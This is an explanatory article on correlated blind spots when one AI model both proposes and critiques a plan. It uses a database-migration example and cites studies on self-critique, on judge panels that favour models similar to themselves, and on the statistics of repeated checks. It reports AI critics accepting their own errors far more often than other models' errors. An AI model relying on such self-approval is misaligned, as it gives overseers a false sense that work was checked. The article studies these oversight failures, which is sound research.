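# Correlated blind spots when one AI model both proposes and critiques a plan

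## How a model comes to check its own plan, and what independence means

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing what text is likely to come next, then uses this to produce text piece by piece. People use such models to write plans, computer programs and answers to questions, and they often want the result checked before they act on it. The easiest checker to use is the model that did the work. A user can type "are you sure?", and many software products now run a review step automatically.

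The *proposer* is the model instance that produces the plan, answer or program. The *critic* judges that output or looks for faults in it, and may be the same model, another model or a person. A *same-model critic* has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds) as the proposer, whatever instructions it gets. A *blind spot* is a class of errors that a given critic reliably fails to flag. If the critic's blind spots coincide with the errors the proposer tends to make, the critic's approval is very weak evidence that the plan is sound.

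Public code gives some idea of how common the arrangement is. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.8 million pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) written by AI coding agents, of which 248,641 had at least one review by an AI. The reviewer was the same product as the author in 208,145 cases and a different product in 45,269; a few thousand had both. These counts don't show how often the author and reviewer were the same model, because two products can share a model and one product can use several. The command-line version of GitHub's Copilot, for example, runs on Claude or GPT models as the user chooses. Often no human takes part in the review. In the repositories that *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined, AI agents alone reviewed 57.6% of the agent-written pull requests that got any review,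 and humans alone reviewed 8.1%.

### A database move with two faults

Suppose an online shop wants to move its database to a new server. The person in charge asks a model for a plan with one constraint: the old server must stay on until someone has tested the new one. The model proposes six steps.

1. Put the website into read-only mode, so that no new orders arrive.
2. Run the regular backup job and restore its output on the new server.
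3. Switch off the old server.
4. Test the new server.
5. Point the website at the new server and reopen it for orders.
6. Erase the old server's disks.

Step 3 comes before step 4, which breaks the constraint. This error is a *slip*. The request and the plan contain everything a critic needs to spot it, and the same model would probably answer correctly if asked directly whether the old server may be turned off before the test.

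The plan also depends on the *false belief* that the backup job copies every table. A year ago an administrator excluded the refunds table to save time, and nobody has mentioned this in the conversation. Every step makes sense if the belief is true. But unless the tests in step 4 happen to look for an old refund, the shop loses the table at step 6. The critic can't find the problem by rereading the plan, however carefully. It has to doubt the belief or check the backup job's settings.

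Early hopes for self-checking rested on the assumption that checking is easier than producing, which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) made explicit in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) provides evidence for this assumption. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model, answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, yet its verdicts on critiques matched those of a far stronger model 95.3% of the time. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model that can correct itself doesn't give the correct answer at the first attempt. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) raised the same worry in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, that a "flaw-aware" model would have avoided the flaw.

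The worry that a model will miss its own errors seems too strong for slips. A model can break a constraint while writing a long plan and still spot the breach afterwards, when its only task is to compare six steps with one sentence. The worry is more justified for false beliefs, because the model relies on the same belief to check the plan as it did to write it.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, make a similar distinction. Some problems are easier to check than to solve because checking takes less computation. With facts, the difference is between recognising something and recalling it, and both depend on what the model learned in training. In their experiments, they taught open models invented facts and then retrained them on changed versions. The models gave the new answer when questioned, but when asked to verify answers they confirmed both the old and the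 new. So a model can approve an answer it would no longer give. The models also learned to verify a fact before they could produce it, which is somewhat reassuring. But Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model's accuracy rises when it filters its own answers, and found that most models gained nothing on tasks that involve retrieving information.

### What the critic shares with the proposer

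The table lists ways to set up a critic for the database plan, roughly from the least to the most separated from the proposer. A *sibling model* is another model from the same developer, such as a smaller or newer version. A *cross-family critic* comes from a separately trained line of models, usually another developer's.

| Critic | Weights | Training data | Conversation | Task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
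| Same turn: the model checks before it finishes its answer | Same | Same | All of it so far | Same |
| Later turn: the user asks for a check afterwards | Same | Same | All of it, with the finished plan | Same |
| Fresh context: a new session that gets the plan | Same | Same | None | Only if someone supplies it |
| Sub-agent: a helper that the proposer starts | Same by default | Same by default | None by default | As the proposer words it |
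| Sibling model | Different | Probably much the same | Usually none | Only if someone supplies it |
| Cross-family critic | Different | Overlapping | Usually none | Only if someone supplies it |
| Human | None | None as such, though people wrote most of it | All, some or none | Often the person's own |

A fresh context removes whatever the conversation contributed to the error. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, recommends one for code review because the model then "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". Whether this helps with the refunds table depends on where the false belief came from. If the user said early on that the backup covers everything, a critic that never saw the remark may well ask whether it does. If the belief came from training, because most backup jobs of this kind do copy every table, the critic will have it in a new session too.

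Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found this second kind of error with questions about medical images. When a model solved questions it had answered wrongly again, without seeing its earlier answer, the new answer was the same as the old error or compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. The figure comes from small open models reading scans and may not apply to plans, but it shows that hiding the first answer can leave most of the error in place.

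Sub-agents are harder to place in the ordering. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a sub-agent in Claude Code uses the main conversation's model unless the user picks another, and it sees none of the conversation. However, the main agent writes the sub-agent's instructions. If it writes "check this migration plan; the backup covers all tables", it passes on its false belief about the backup. A session that a person opens with only the request and the plan would be more independent of the proposer. Claude Code also has a variant called a fork, which inherits the whole conversation, so for this purpose it is equivalent to a later turn.

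GitHub has built a critic from a different model family into Copilot's command-line agent. The critic can review a plan before the agent starts to carry it out, which is when the shop would want to hear about its refunds. GitHub's reason is that a model reviewing its own work has "the same training data and techniques, the same blind spots". At first, a GPT model reviewed the work of Claude models; in May 2026, GitHub (2026) added the reverse pairing.

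The reasoning is plausible, but using a model from a different developer doesn't establish that the errors differ. Developers train on overlapping text, and if most of that text treats backup jobs as complete, models from two companies can easily share the belief. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, breaks independence into four yes-or-no properties: whether the critic is cut off from the conversation that produced the work, whether it reviews without memory of earlier rounds, whether it is not subordinate to the proposer, and whether it is a different model. Song's definition includes the caveat that being a different model guarantees neither different training data nor uncorrelated errors.

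Song treats whether the critic sees the original request as a separate question. In the database plan, withholding the request keeps anything false in it from the critic, but also hides the constraint about the old server. A critic with only the six steps might still object to step 3 out of general caution, but it cannot know that the step breaks a rule. More separation is therefore not always better, because the critic needs the task description to recognize a slip.

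A human critic may make the same error as the proposer, despite sharing no weights with it. For example, if the critic is the person who asked for the plan, the mistaken belief about the backup may have come from them.

### Critique and voting

*Self-critique* means that a model looks for faults in a particular output of its own. In the database example, someone would ask the model what is wrong with its six steps. *Self-consistency* means that someone samples the same model many times on the same question and takes the most common answer. For the database, they would ask for a migration plan twenty separate times and count how many plans switch off the old server before the test, without checking any of the plans for faults.

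In experiments, it is easy to confuse the benefit of critique with the benefit of the extra model calls it requires, which can help by themselves. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of one model debate each other's answers to school mathematics problems. Debate reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but taking the majority of nine separate answers reached 88.2%. A trial of self-critique therefore needs a comparison that uses as many calls without any critique.

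### Wrong verdicts

A critic that must approve or reject a proposal can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is approval of a wrong proposal, such as letting the shop erase its refunds. A *false rejection* is an objection to a sound proposal. If the plan had been correct, sending it back because of the read-only mode in step 1 would have been a false rejection.

The rates of false acceptance and false rejection both matter, because a critic can bring either one to zero by giving the same verdict every time. Same-model critics often lean towards approval. Jin and colleagues had six models judge their own answers, each in a fresh context. The rate of false acceptance averaged 71.0%, and false acceptance was more frequent than false rejection in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. Instructions can push a critic towards rejection instead. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told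 to find gaps "will usually report some, even when the work is sound", and that acting on all of them leads to needless code.

Unlike a right-or-wrong question, a plan can have several faults, and a critic can correctly reject it without finding them all. A critic may reject the database plan because of step 3 and never notice the backup. Any tally of verdicts would count that as a success. But the proposer then swaps steps 3 and 4, the critic approves the new version, and the refunds are still lost. An evaluation therefore has to check separately whether the critic caught each fault.

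### Independence

A definition of independence between critic and proposer has to hold the quality of the plan fixed. A good critic approves when the proposer succeeded and objects when it failed, so its verdicts depend on how the proposer did. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such checks, holds quality fixed by assuming a verifier whose errors are independent of the generator's "given correctness".

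A critic is independent of the proposer in this sense if its chance of missing a fault doesn't depend on whether the fault is one that the proposer makes. Suppose the critic reviews faulty migration plans with the names removed, some written by the proposer and the rest by other models and by people. It is independent if it misses a fifth of the faults in both groups, but not if it misses three fifths of the proposer's faults and a fifth of the others'.

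A raw comparison of this kind can mislead, because some proposers make mistakes that are harder for any verifier to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 generating models with 15 verifying ones and found that weak generators' errors were easier to detect, partly because weak models visibly contradict themselves. In a small sample from *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro detected errors least well in its own solutions. This could reflect a shared blind spot, but the proposer's strength explains at least part of the pattern, since all three verifiers compared found errors more easily in the work of the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.

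Jin and colleagues designed their test to address this difficulty. Each of six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told which model had written them. They then adjusted for how readily each verifier approved answers and how convincing each model's errors were to all the verifiers. After these adjustments, all six models were still more likely to accept an error when it was their own, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A verifier that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at the lower ratio and about 90% at the higher. By the definition above, none of the six was an independent check on its own answers, even in a fresh context.

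A critic can score well on a general test and still miss many of a particular proposer's errors. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a critic catches 95 of 100 faulty plans from many different authors, and that the five it misses all assume a complete backup. Now give it 100 faulty plans from a proposer that makes this assumption in 60 of them. If it again misses every plan with that assumption and no others, it catches 40. A critic that catches 70 of every 100 faulty plans, regardless of the type of fault, would score lower on the general test but catch 30 more of this proposer's faulty plans. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, concludes that to learn how often a critic will miss the proposer's errors, one has to test it on errors the proposer actually made, because tests with planted errors or other authors' errors can overstate the critic's accuracy.

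## The statistics of a check that shares errors with what it checks

Suppose a company asks a model for 1,000 migration plans, each for a different database, and the model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. A critic approves 90% of the right plans and 20% of the wrong ones, and the company discards the rest. That leaves 720 right plans and 40 wrong ones, so one pass by the critic has cut the error rate from 20% to 5.3%.

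The company then runs the critic again on the 760 approved plans. If the second pass is independent of the first, it approves 90% of the 720 right plans (648) and 20% of the 40 wrong ones (8), so 8 of the 656 remaining plans are wrong, or 1.2%. Each further independent pass multiplies the ratio of right to wrong plans by 4.5 (90% divided by 20%), so a few passes would make errors very rare.

### The same critic with a blind spot

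Now suppose 15% of the wrong plans, 30 of the 200, fall in a blind spot where the critic always approves. If its average miss rate is still 20%, it approves 40 wrong plans on the first pass, so it must approve 10 of the other 170, or one in 17. After one pass the company again has 720 right plans and 40 wrong ones, so someone who ran the critic only once could not tell this case from the earlier one.

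The second pass approves all 30 blind-spot plans again. It approves one in 17 of the 10 other wrong plans, or 0.6 of a plan on average. That leaves 30.6 wrong plans and 648 right ones, so 4.5% of the approved plans are wrong.

| Passes | Right plans left | Wrong plans left, independent passes | Share wrong | Wrong plans left, with blind spot | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 200 | 20% | 200 | 20% |
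| 1 | 720 | 40 | 5.3% | 40 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 648 | 8 | 1.2% | 30.6 | 4.5% |
| 3 | 583 | 1.6 | 0.3% | 30.0 | 4.9% |
| 5 | 472 | 0.06 | 0.01% | 30.0 | 6.0% |

After the second pass, the error rate goes back up. Almost all the remaining wrong plans are in the blind spot, so further passes can't remove them, but each pass still rejects a tenth of the right plans. After nineteen passes, 21.7% of the approved plans would be wrong, which is worse than not checking.

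This rise depends on the critic rejecting right plans at random. If it objected to the same 80 right plans every time, later passes would do no further harm, and the error rate would settle at 4.0%. Real critics probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

In the general case, Han gives each wrong answer its own probability α of being approved by the critic. A wrong answer survives k passes with probability α^k, so the share of wrong answers that survive is the average of α^k. The answers that survive the early passes are mostly those with a high α, so later passes catch few of them. In one of Han's examples, half of the answers are wrong at the start, the critic misses 30% of errors, and its verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five passes, 4.7% of the approved answers are wrong, about twenty times the 0.24% expected if the verdicts were independent.

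Han also lets the approval rate vary among right answers. In the long run, extra passes then help if right answers that the critic almost always approves are more common than wrong answers it almost always approves, and do harm if they are rarer. They can do harm even when the critic approves right answers more often on average. In Han's example, a critic approves 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but the share of right answers among those approved eventually falls towards zero as passes are added.

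Two verdicts on each of a set of known errors are enough to estimate the correlation between passes. The size of the blind spot is much harder to measure. With eight verdicts per error, an error that the critic approves 95% of the time will get eight approvals in about two cases out of three, making it indistinguishable from an error the critic never catches.

So far the critic has only filtered plans. If the model revises its answer after each critique, accuracy can level off even without a blind spot. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula in which accuracy approaches an upper limit, with the remaining gap shrinking by a constant factor each round. For example, suppose each round leaves 95% of right answers right and repairs 30% of wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82% after one round, but it can't pass 85.7%,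 because at that point the model spoils as many answers as it repairs.

### Why separate attempts fail together

In the blind-spot example, neither pass sees the other's verdict. Both passes miss the same plans because some plans are harder for the critic than others. Software engineers worked out the mathematics of this in the 1980s while studying *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately in the hope that a bug in one version will be absent from the others.

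Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on x. This is a measure of how difficult the input is. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x) × θ(x). The probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is therefore the average of θ², and by the definition of variance

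average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The square of the average is the answer if we assume independence. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so programs fail together more often than the product of their failure rates, even if the teams never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee stress that "independent" in their model describes how the programs are developed, not how they fail.

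The same formula applies to the critic's two passes. The critic's miss rate averages 0.2 over the wrong plans, and the square of that is 0.04. The rate is 1 for the blind-spot plans and 1/17 for the rest, so its variance is 0.113. The two passes together miss 0.04 + 0.113 = 15.3% of the 200 wrong plans, or 30.6 plans, as shown in the table.

Shared errors can have a much larger effect when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) works through a case in which a single program fails on 0.58% of demands. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of demands. They actually both fail on 0.37%, roughly 110 times as often.

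Majority voting also makes results worse on inputs that most programs get wrong. If 70% of the possible programs fail on an input, a majority of three will fail on it 78% of the time. Voting may still be worthwhile overall. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) found that programs written by AI agents failed together far more often than independence predicts, but that majority voting still reduced failures.

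Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers draw on the same stock of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if the two teams have to use different ones, such as different programming languages. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the probability that both programs fail becomes

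(average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB.

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

We can treat a proposer and a critic as two methods in this sense. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 databases are ordinary and 200 are unusual. The proposer gets the plan wrong for 10% of the ordinary databases and 60% of the unusual ones, which makes 80 + 120 = 200 errors, as before. Here are three critics that each approve 90% of correct plans and would each miss 20% of errors if the errors were spread evenly over the databases.

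| Critic's miss rate on ordinary databases | On unusual databases | Wrong plans approved | Share of approved plans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 8 + 72 = 80 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 20% | 16 + 24 = 40 | 5.3% |
| 24% | 4% | 19.2 + 4.8 = 24 | 3.2% |

The critic in the top row shares the proposer's weaknesses and misses 40% of its errors. The critic in the bottom row is weak where the proposer is strong, and does better than an independent critic.

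It's unclear how often the favourable case, a negative covariance, occurs. Littlewood and Miller calculated the covariance for two experiments with real programs. It was positive in one and negative in the other, but Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and they see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. A mixed pair of methods has an advantage even when the covariance is positive. Since (θA − θB)² is never negative, the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is at most the average of the rates for a pair of A programs and a pair of B programs. But if method B is much less reliable than A, two A programs may be a better choice than a mixed pair. For majority votes among three programs, Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct cases where a mixture of methods does worse than a single method.

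### How many votes a panel is worth

Instead of running one critic repeatedly, the company might ask a panel of critics to vote. The usual measure of correlation between two judges is *phi* (φ). It is the ordinary correlation between the two judges' lists of results, with a 1 for each item a judge gets wrong and a 0 for each item it gets right. If each judge errs on 20% of items, they would both err on 4% by chance. If they both err on 12%, then φ = (0.12 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

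Now take k judges with the same error rate e and the same φ between every pair. On each item some fraction of the panel errs, and this fraction varies from item to item. The less it varies, the more reliable the majority (provided that e is below one half). Each judge's list has variance e(1 − e). The variance of the panel's average has two parts: k terms for the judges' own variances and k(k − 1) terms for the covariances between them, all divided by k². This gives

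variance = e(1 − e) × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

For n independent judges, the variance would be e(1 − e) / n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ and never exceeds it.

| φ | 3 judges | 9 judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used this formula to show that a panel of nine models carried about as much information as two independent judges. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, applied it to repeated samples from a single model. The samples are independent for any given question, but their correctness is correlated across questions because some questions are harder for the model than others, which is the mechanism Eckhardt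 and Lee described.

The formula assumes that every pair of judges is equally correlated. Kohli calculated the effective number a second way, without this assumption, and got nearly the same result. More seriously, two critics with the same φ can differ a lot in what they eventually catch, because φ doesn't capture everything about how errors overlap. In the blind-spot example, the correlation between two passes over the wrong plans is 0.113 / 0.16 = 0.71, and five passes let 30 of the 200 wrong plans through. If the miss rate instead varied smoothly between plans (following the beta distribution that Han uses), with the same average and the same φ, five passes would let 22 through, and the number would keep falling with more passes.

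### Error consistency and CAPA

Raw agreement between two models is misleading, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by both being right. Geirhos and colleagues introduced *error consistency* in 2020 to correct for this when comparing image classifiers with people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the formula as

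error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the fraction of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is the fraction on which they would agree if they were independent, which is the product of their accuracies plus the product of their error rates. If two models are each right 80% of the time and both wrong on 12% of questions, they are both right on 72%, so the observed agreement is 84%. The expected agreement is 64% + 4% = 68%, and the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. This equals φ here, as it always does when the two error rates are equal.

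Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers the models give. Two models that get every question wrong count as fully agreeing, even if their answers always differ. This matters for a critic that checks an answer by solving the problem again, because if it reaches a different wrong answer, the mismatch will show that at least one answer is wrong.

Goel and colleagues define their extension, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), for multiple-choice questions. They keep the form of the formula but change how observed and expected agreement are calculated. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, this is the product of the two models' probabilities for each option, summed over the options, and the measure averages the result over questions.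 Expected agreement is the sum of two probabilities, which depend on p₁ and p₂, the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Independent models would agree on the correct option with probability p₁ × p₂. They would agree on a wrong one with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1), where m is the number of options, since the formula spreads their errors evenly over the wrong options.

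Suppose the two models from before answer questions with four options and are always certain of their choice. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. If they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, observed agreement is 0.84 and CAPA is 0.54. If they always choose different wrong options, observed agreement is 0.72 and CAPA is 0.19. Error consistency is 0.5 in both cases.

Using probabilities also avoids arbitrary jumps in measured agreement. If one model gives two options 49% and 51%, and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top answers differ although the models are almost identical. CAPA calculates their observed agreement as about 0.50. As a side effect, an uncertain model scores below 1 even when compared with itself.

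Both measures describe how two models answer questions. A critic instead judges an answer it is given, and it may be better or worse at this than its own answers suggest.

### Verifier gain

A critic's accuracy can be a poor guide to its usefulness. If a proposer is right 90% of the time, a critic that approves every plan is also right 90% of the time, but it adds nothing. Another critic approves 70% of the right plans and 10% of the wrong ones, so only 72% of its verdicts are correct. But out of 1,000 plans, it approves 630 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so 98.4% of the approved plans are right.

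Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure *verifier gain*, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the proposer's accuracy without a critic. If the proposer's accuracy is a, and the critic approves a fraction t of right answers and f of wrong ones, then

gain = a·t / (a·t + (1 − a)·f) − a.

The critic that approves everything has a gain of zero, and the stricter one has a gain of 8.4 percentage points. A critic's gain is positive whenever t is greater than f, which can be true even when the critic shares many of the proposer's errors.

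Lu and colleagues intend the measure to predict what happens when a user keeps asking for new answers until the critic accepts one. In their tests of 144 pairs of proposer and critic, with up to ten attempts per problem, the prediction became more accurate as the number of attempts grew. But it can fail if the proposer repeats its errors. In the example of the 1,000 databases, the critic's predicted gain is 94.7% − 80% = 14.7 points. If the proposer gets the same 200 databases wrong however often the company asks, the critic keeps rejecting plans for each one until, after five attempts on average, it approves a wrong one. The company ends up with 200 wrong plans, so the actual gain is zero. The formula is a good guide if the company drops the databases whose plans fail the check, or if a new attempt has a fair chance of being right.

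### A bound from a hidden variable

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, a preprint, tries to prove a general limit on what repeated self-critique can achieve. Let T stand for whether the output is correct, G for the output itself and A₁ to A_k for the verdicts from k rounds of critique. Z is a hidden variable that records which areas the model family struggles with. The proof assumes that for someone who already knows G and Z, the verdicts together carry no further information about T. The conclusion is

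I(T; A₁, …, A_k | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G).

Here I stands for *mutual information*, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and "| G" means that the output is already known. The proof starts from the fact that the verdicts and Z together carry at least as much information about T as the verdicts alone. By assumption, the verdicts add no information about T beyond what Z provides, so the two together carry exactly as much as Z. The verdicts alone therefore can't carry more than Z does, however many rounds there are.

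The result depends on assuming that all the verdicts jointly add nothing to Z. The February 2026 version of *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* assumed only that each verdict on its own adds nothing, which isn't enough. Two critics could each approve half of the right plans and half of the wrong ones, yet agree on every right plan and disagree on every wrong one. Either verdict alone would be useless, but the two together would show whether a plan is right. The April version corrects this by using the joint assumption.

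A harder problem is how to define Z. If Z can be anything, it can encode whether the output is correct, and then the bound is true but rules nothing out. Brilliant acknowledges this and says researchers must define Z in advance, for example with an existing list of 17 types of error that language models make. But labeling a plan with an error type already implies that the plan contains an error. For the bound to rule anything out, the labels would have to describe tasks, not mistakes. Even with a suitable Z, the limit could be high, and Brilliant doesn't show that it is low for any real model.

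The assumption also seems too strong for many ordinary checks. A critic that sees the request can catch a slip by comparing the plan with it, and what it learns doesn't have to come through Z. Brilliant concedes that the result doesn't cover critics that make real use of the task. The critic with the blind spot doesn't satisfy the assumption either. Outside the blind spot it approves 90% of right plans and 6% of wrong ones, so its verdict is very informative even to someone who knows that the plan lies outside. The critic still has a ceiling, which Han's model explains without assuming that the critic is useless outside the blind spot.

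The preprint also contains a simpler bound that doesn't involve a hidden variable. Approval multiplies the odds that a plan is right by t/f, and since t is at most 1, it can't multiply them by more than 1/f. At the 71.0% rate of false acceptance that Jin and colleagues found for questions about medical images, one approval multiplies the odds by at most 1.41. For the 1,000 migration plans, this would lower the error rate among approved plans from 20% to 15.1% at best. Jin and colleagues also found that a model's odds of misjudging an answer were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the conditions Brilliant worries about do occur, at least on that task.

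The February version presented a new session with the same model as a way to break the correlation. In April, Brilliant called this only an engineering heuristic, because the new session uses the same weights.

### When checking is easier than solving

A model may have to try many possibilities and backtrack to solve a hard Sudoku, but to check a finished grid it only has to look for repeated digits in the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Most of the mistakes that lead to a wrong solution, such as losing track of a branch, have no counterpart in the check. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, solving and checking are different methods with different difficulty functions, even when the same weights do both. A same-model critic can therefore be useful even if it has all the proposer's blind spots, because those blind spots concern a task the critic doesn't need to do.

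Lu and colleagues found that verifiers helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, although models gained little from checking their own answers on any task. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes self-correction work in general. It did find that self-correction worked on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers split into parts that the model can check one at a time.

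*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results when models review their own answers. The review helped identify untrustworthy answers on some tasks, but much of its advantage disappeared when compared with better confidence scores from the first pass. The paper suggests that a model may detect its own shaky reasoning but still fail to detect that a fluent answer is false.

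The value of a same-model critic depends heavily on the mix of errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 plans are wrong, and the critic approves 90% of right plans, 5% of plans with a slip, and 90% of plans that rest on a false belief it shares. If all 200 wrong plans contain slips, the critic approves 10 of them along with 720 right plans, so 1.4% of the approved plans are wrong. If 100 contain slips and 100 rest on shared false beliefs, it approves 95 wrong plans, and 11.7% of the approved plans are wrong. If all 200 rest on shared false beliefs, it approves 180 of them, and 20% of the approved plans are wrong, the same as before the check.

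## Do different models make the same mistakes? Benchmarks, judge panels and programs

A second opinion from another developer's model is useful only if that model makes different mistakes from the proposer. Researchers can study this without asking any model to critique a plan, by giving several models the same tasks and comparing which tasks each one gets wrong.

### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers already collected by two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choices would match a third of the time, because every Helm question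 has three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choices.

Random choice is a low baseline, though. Exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people who get a question wrong probably cluster on those too. So agreement above chance doesn't show that models have a weakness people lack. But for someone using one model to check another, it hardly matters why the errors coincide.

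Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of these. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A user who compared the two models' answers to find errors would have missed almost all of the questions both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues then looked for what predicts agreement on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture another 7.6. On Helm, where the architecture is often secret, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 13.5 points higher on Helm and 5.0 points higher on Hugging Face. Goel and colleagues, using their similarity measure CAPA, also found that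 models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

### Sharing an error and missing it

These results apply directly only to a critic that solves the problem itself and compares answers, because they don't measure how well a model checks work. Such a critic passes a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one. Kim and colleagues simulated critics of this kind by using the answers of each developer's most accurate model as the answer key. Each simulated critic overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

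A critic reading a plan may catch a mistake it would have made itself. It may also approve a wrong answer it would not have given, as the retrained models of Davidson and colleagues did. The correlation between models' errors when they answer questions is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what a critic will miss.

Goel and colleagues came closer to testing how models check each other's work. They gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, once with answer options and once without. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar the models were to each other. Nine judge models then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct ones. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's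 answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, since models similar to a judge might get higher marks simply because they are better. The correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and statistically significant for all nine judges. This makes it likely that the judges shared blind spots with the models they resembled, but doesn't prove it. At a given level of accuracy, a model can get a higher average mark because the judge accepts more of its wrong answers or because the judge rejects fewer of its right ones, and only accepting wrong answers is a blind spot.

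### Nine judges that agree too often

In studies of judge panels, every model judges the same items, and researchers compare the models' errors. These comparisons show how much a second critic adds to a first, but not how much the first critic adds to the proposer.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs. The average φ between two judges was 0.39, which gives the nine judges 2.18 effective votes.

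All nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. All nine gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence. Unanimity is still informative, since a single judge was wrong about 32% of the time, but it does not make a label nearly certain. A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%.

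Some of these errors reflect disagreement among people about the right label. In 22 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, fewer than half of the people had chosen the "correct" label. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

Kohli also tried to separate shared mistakes from shared difficulty. In a simulation, the judges voted independently but erred more often on items that people disagreed about. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time, and difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the gap between simulated and actual accuracy (13.5% with a finer division of the items). This is weaker evidence for shared mistakes than it seems, because the items people disagree about are not necessarily the ones that models get wrong most often. In Eckhardt and Lee's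 terms, a blind spot common to all nine models is an extreme case of shared difficulty.

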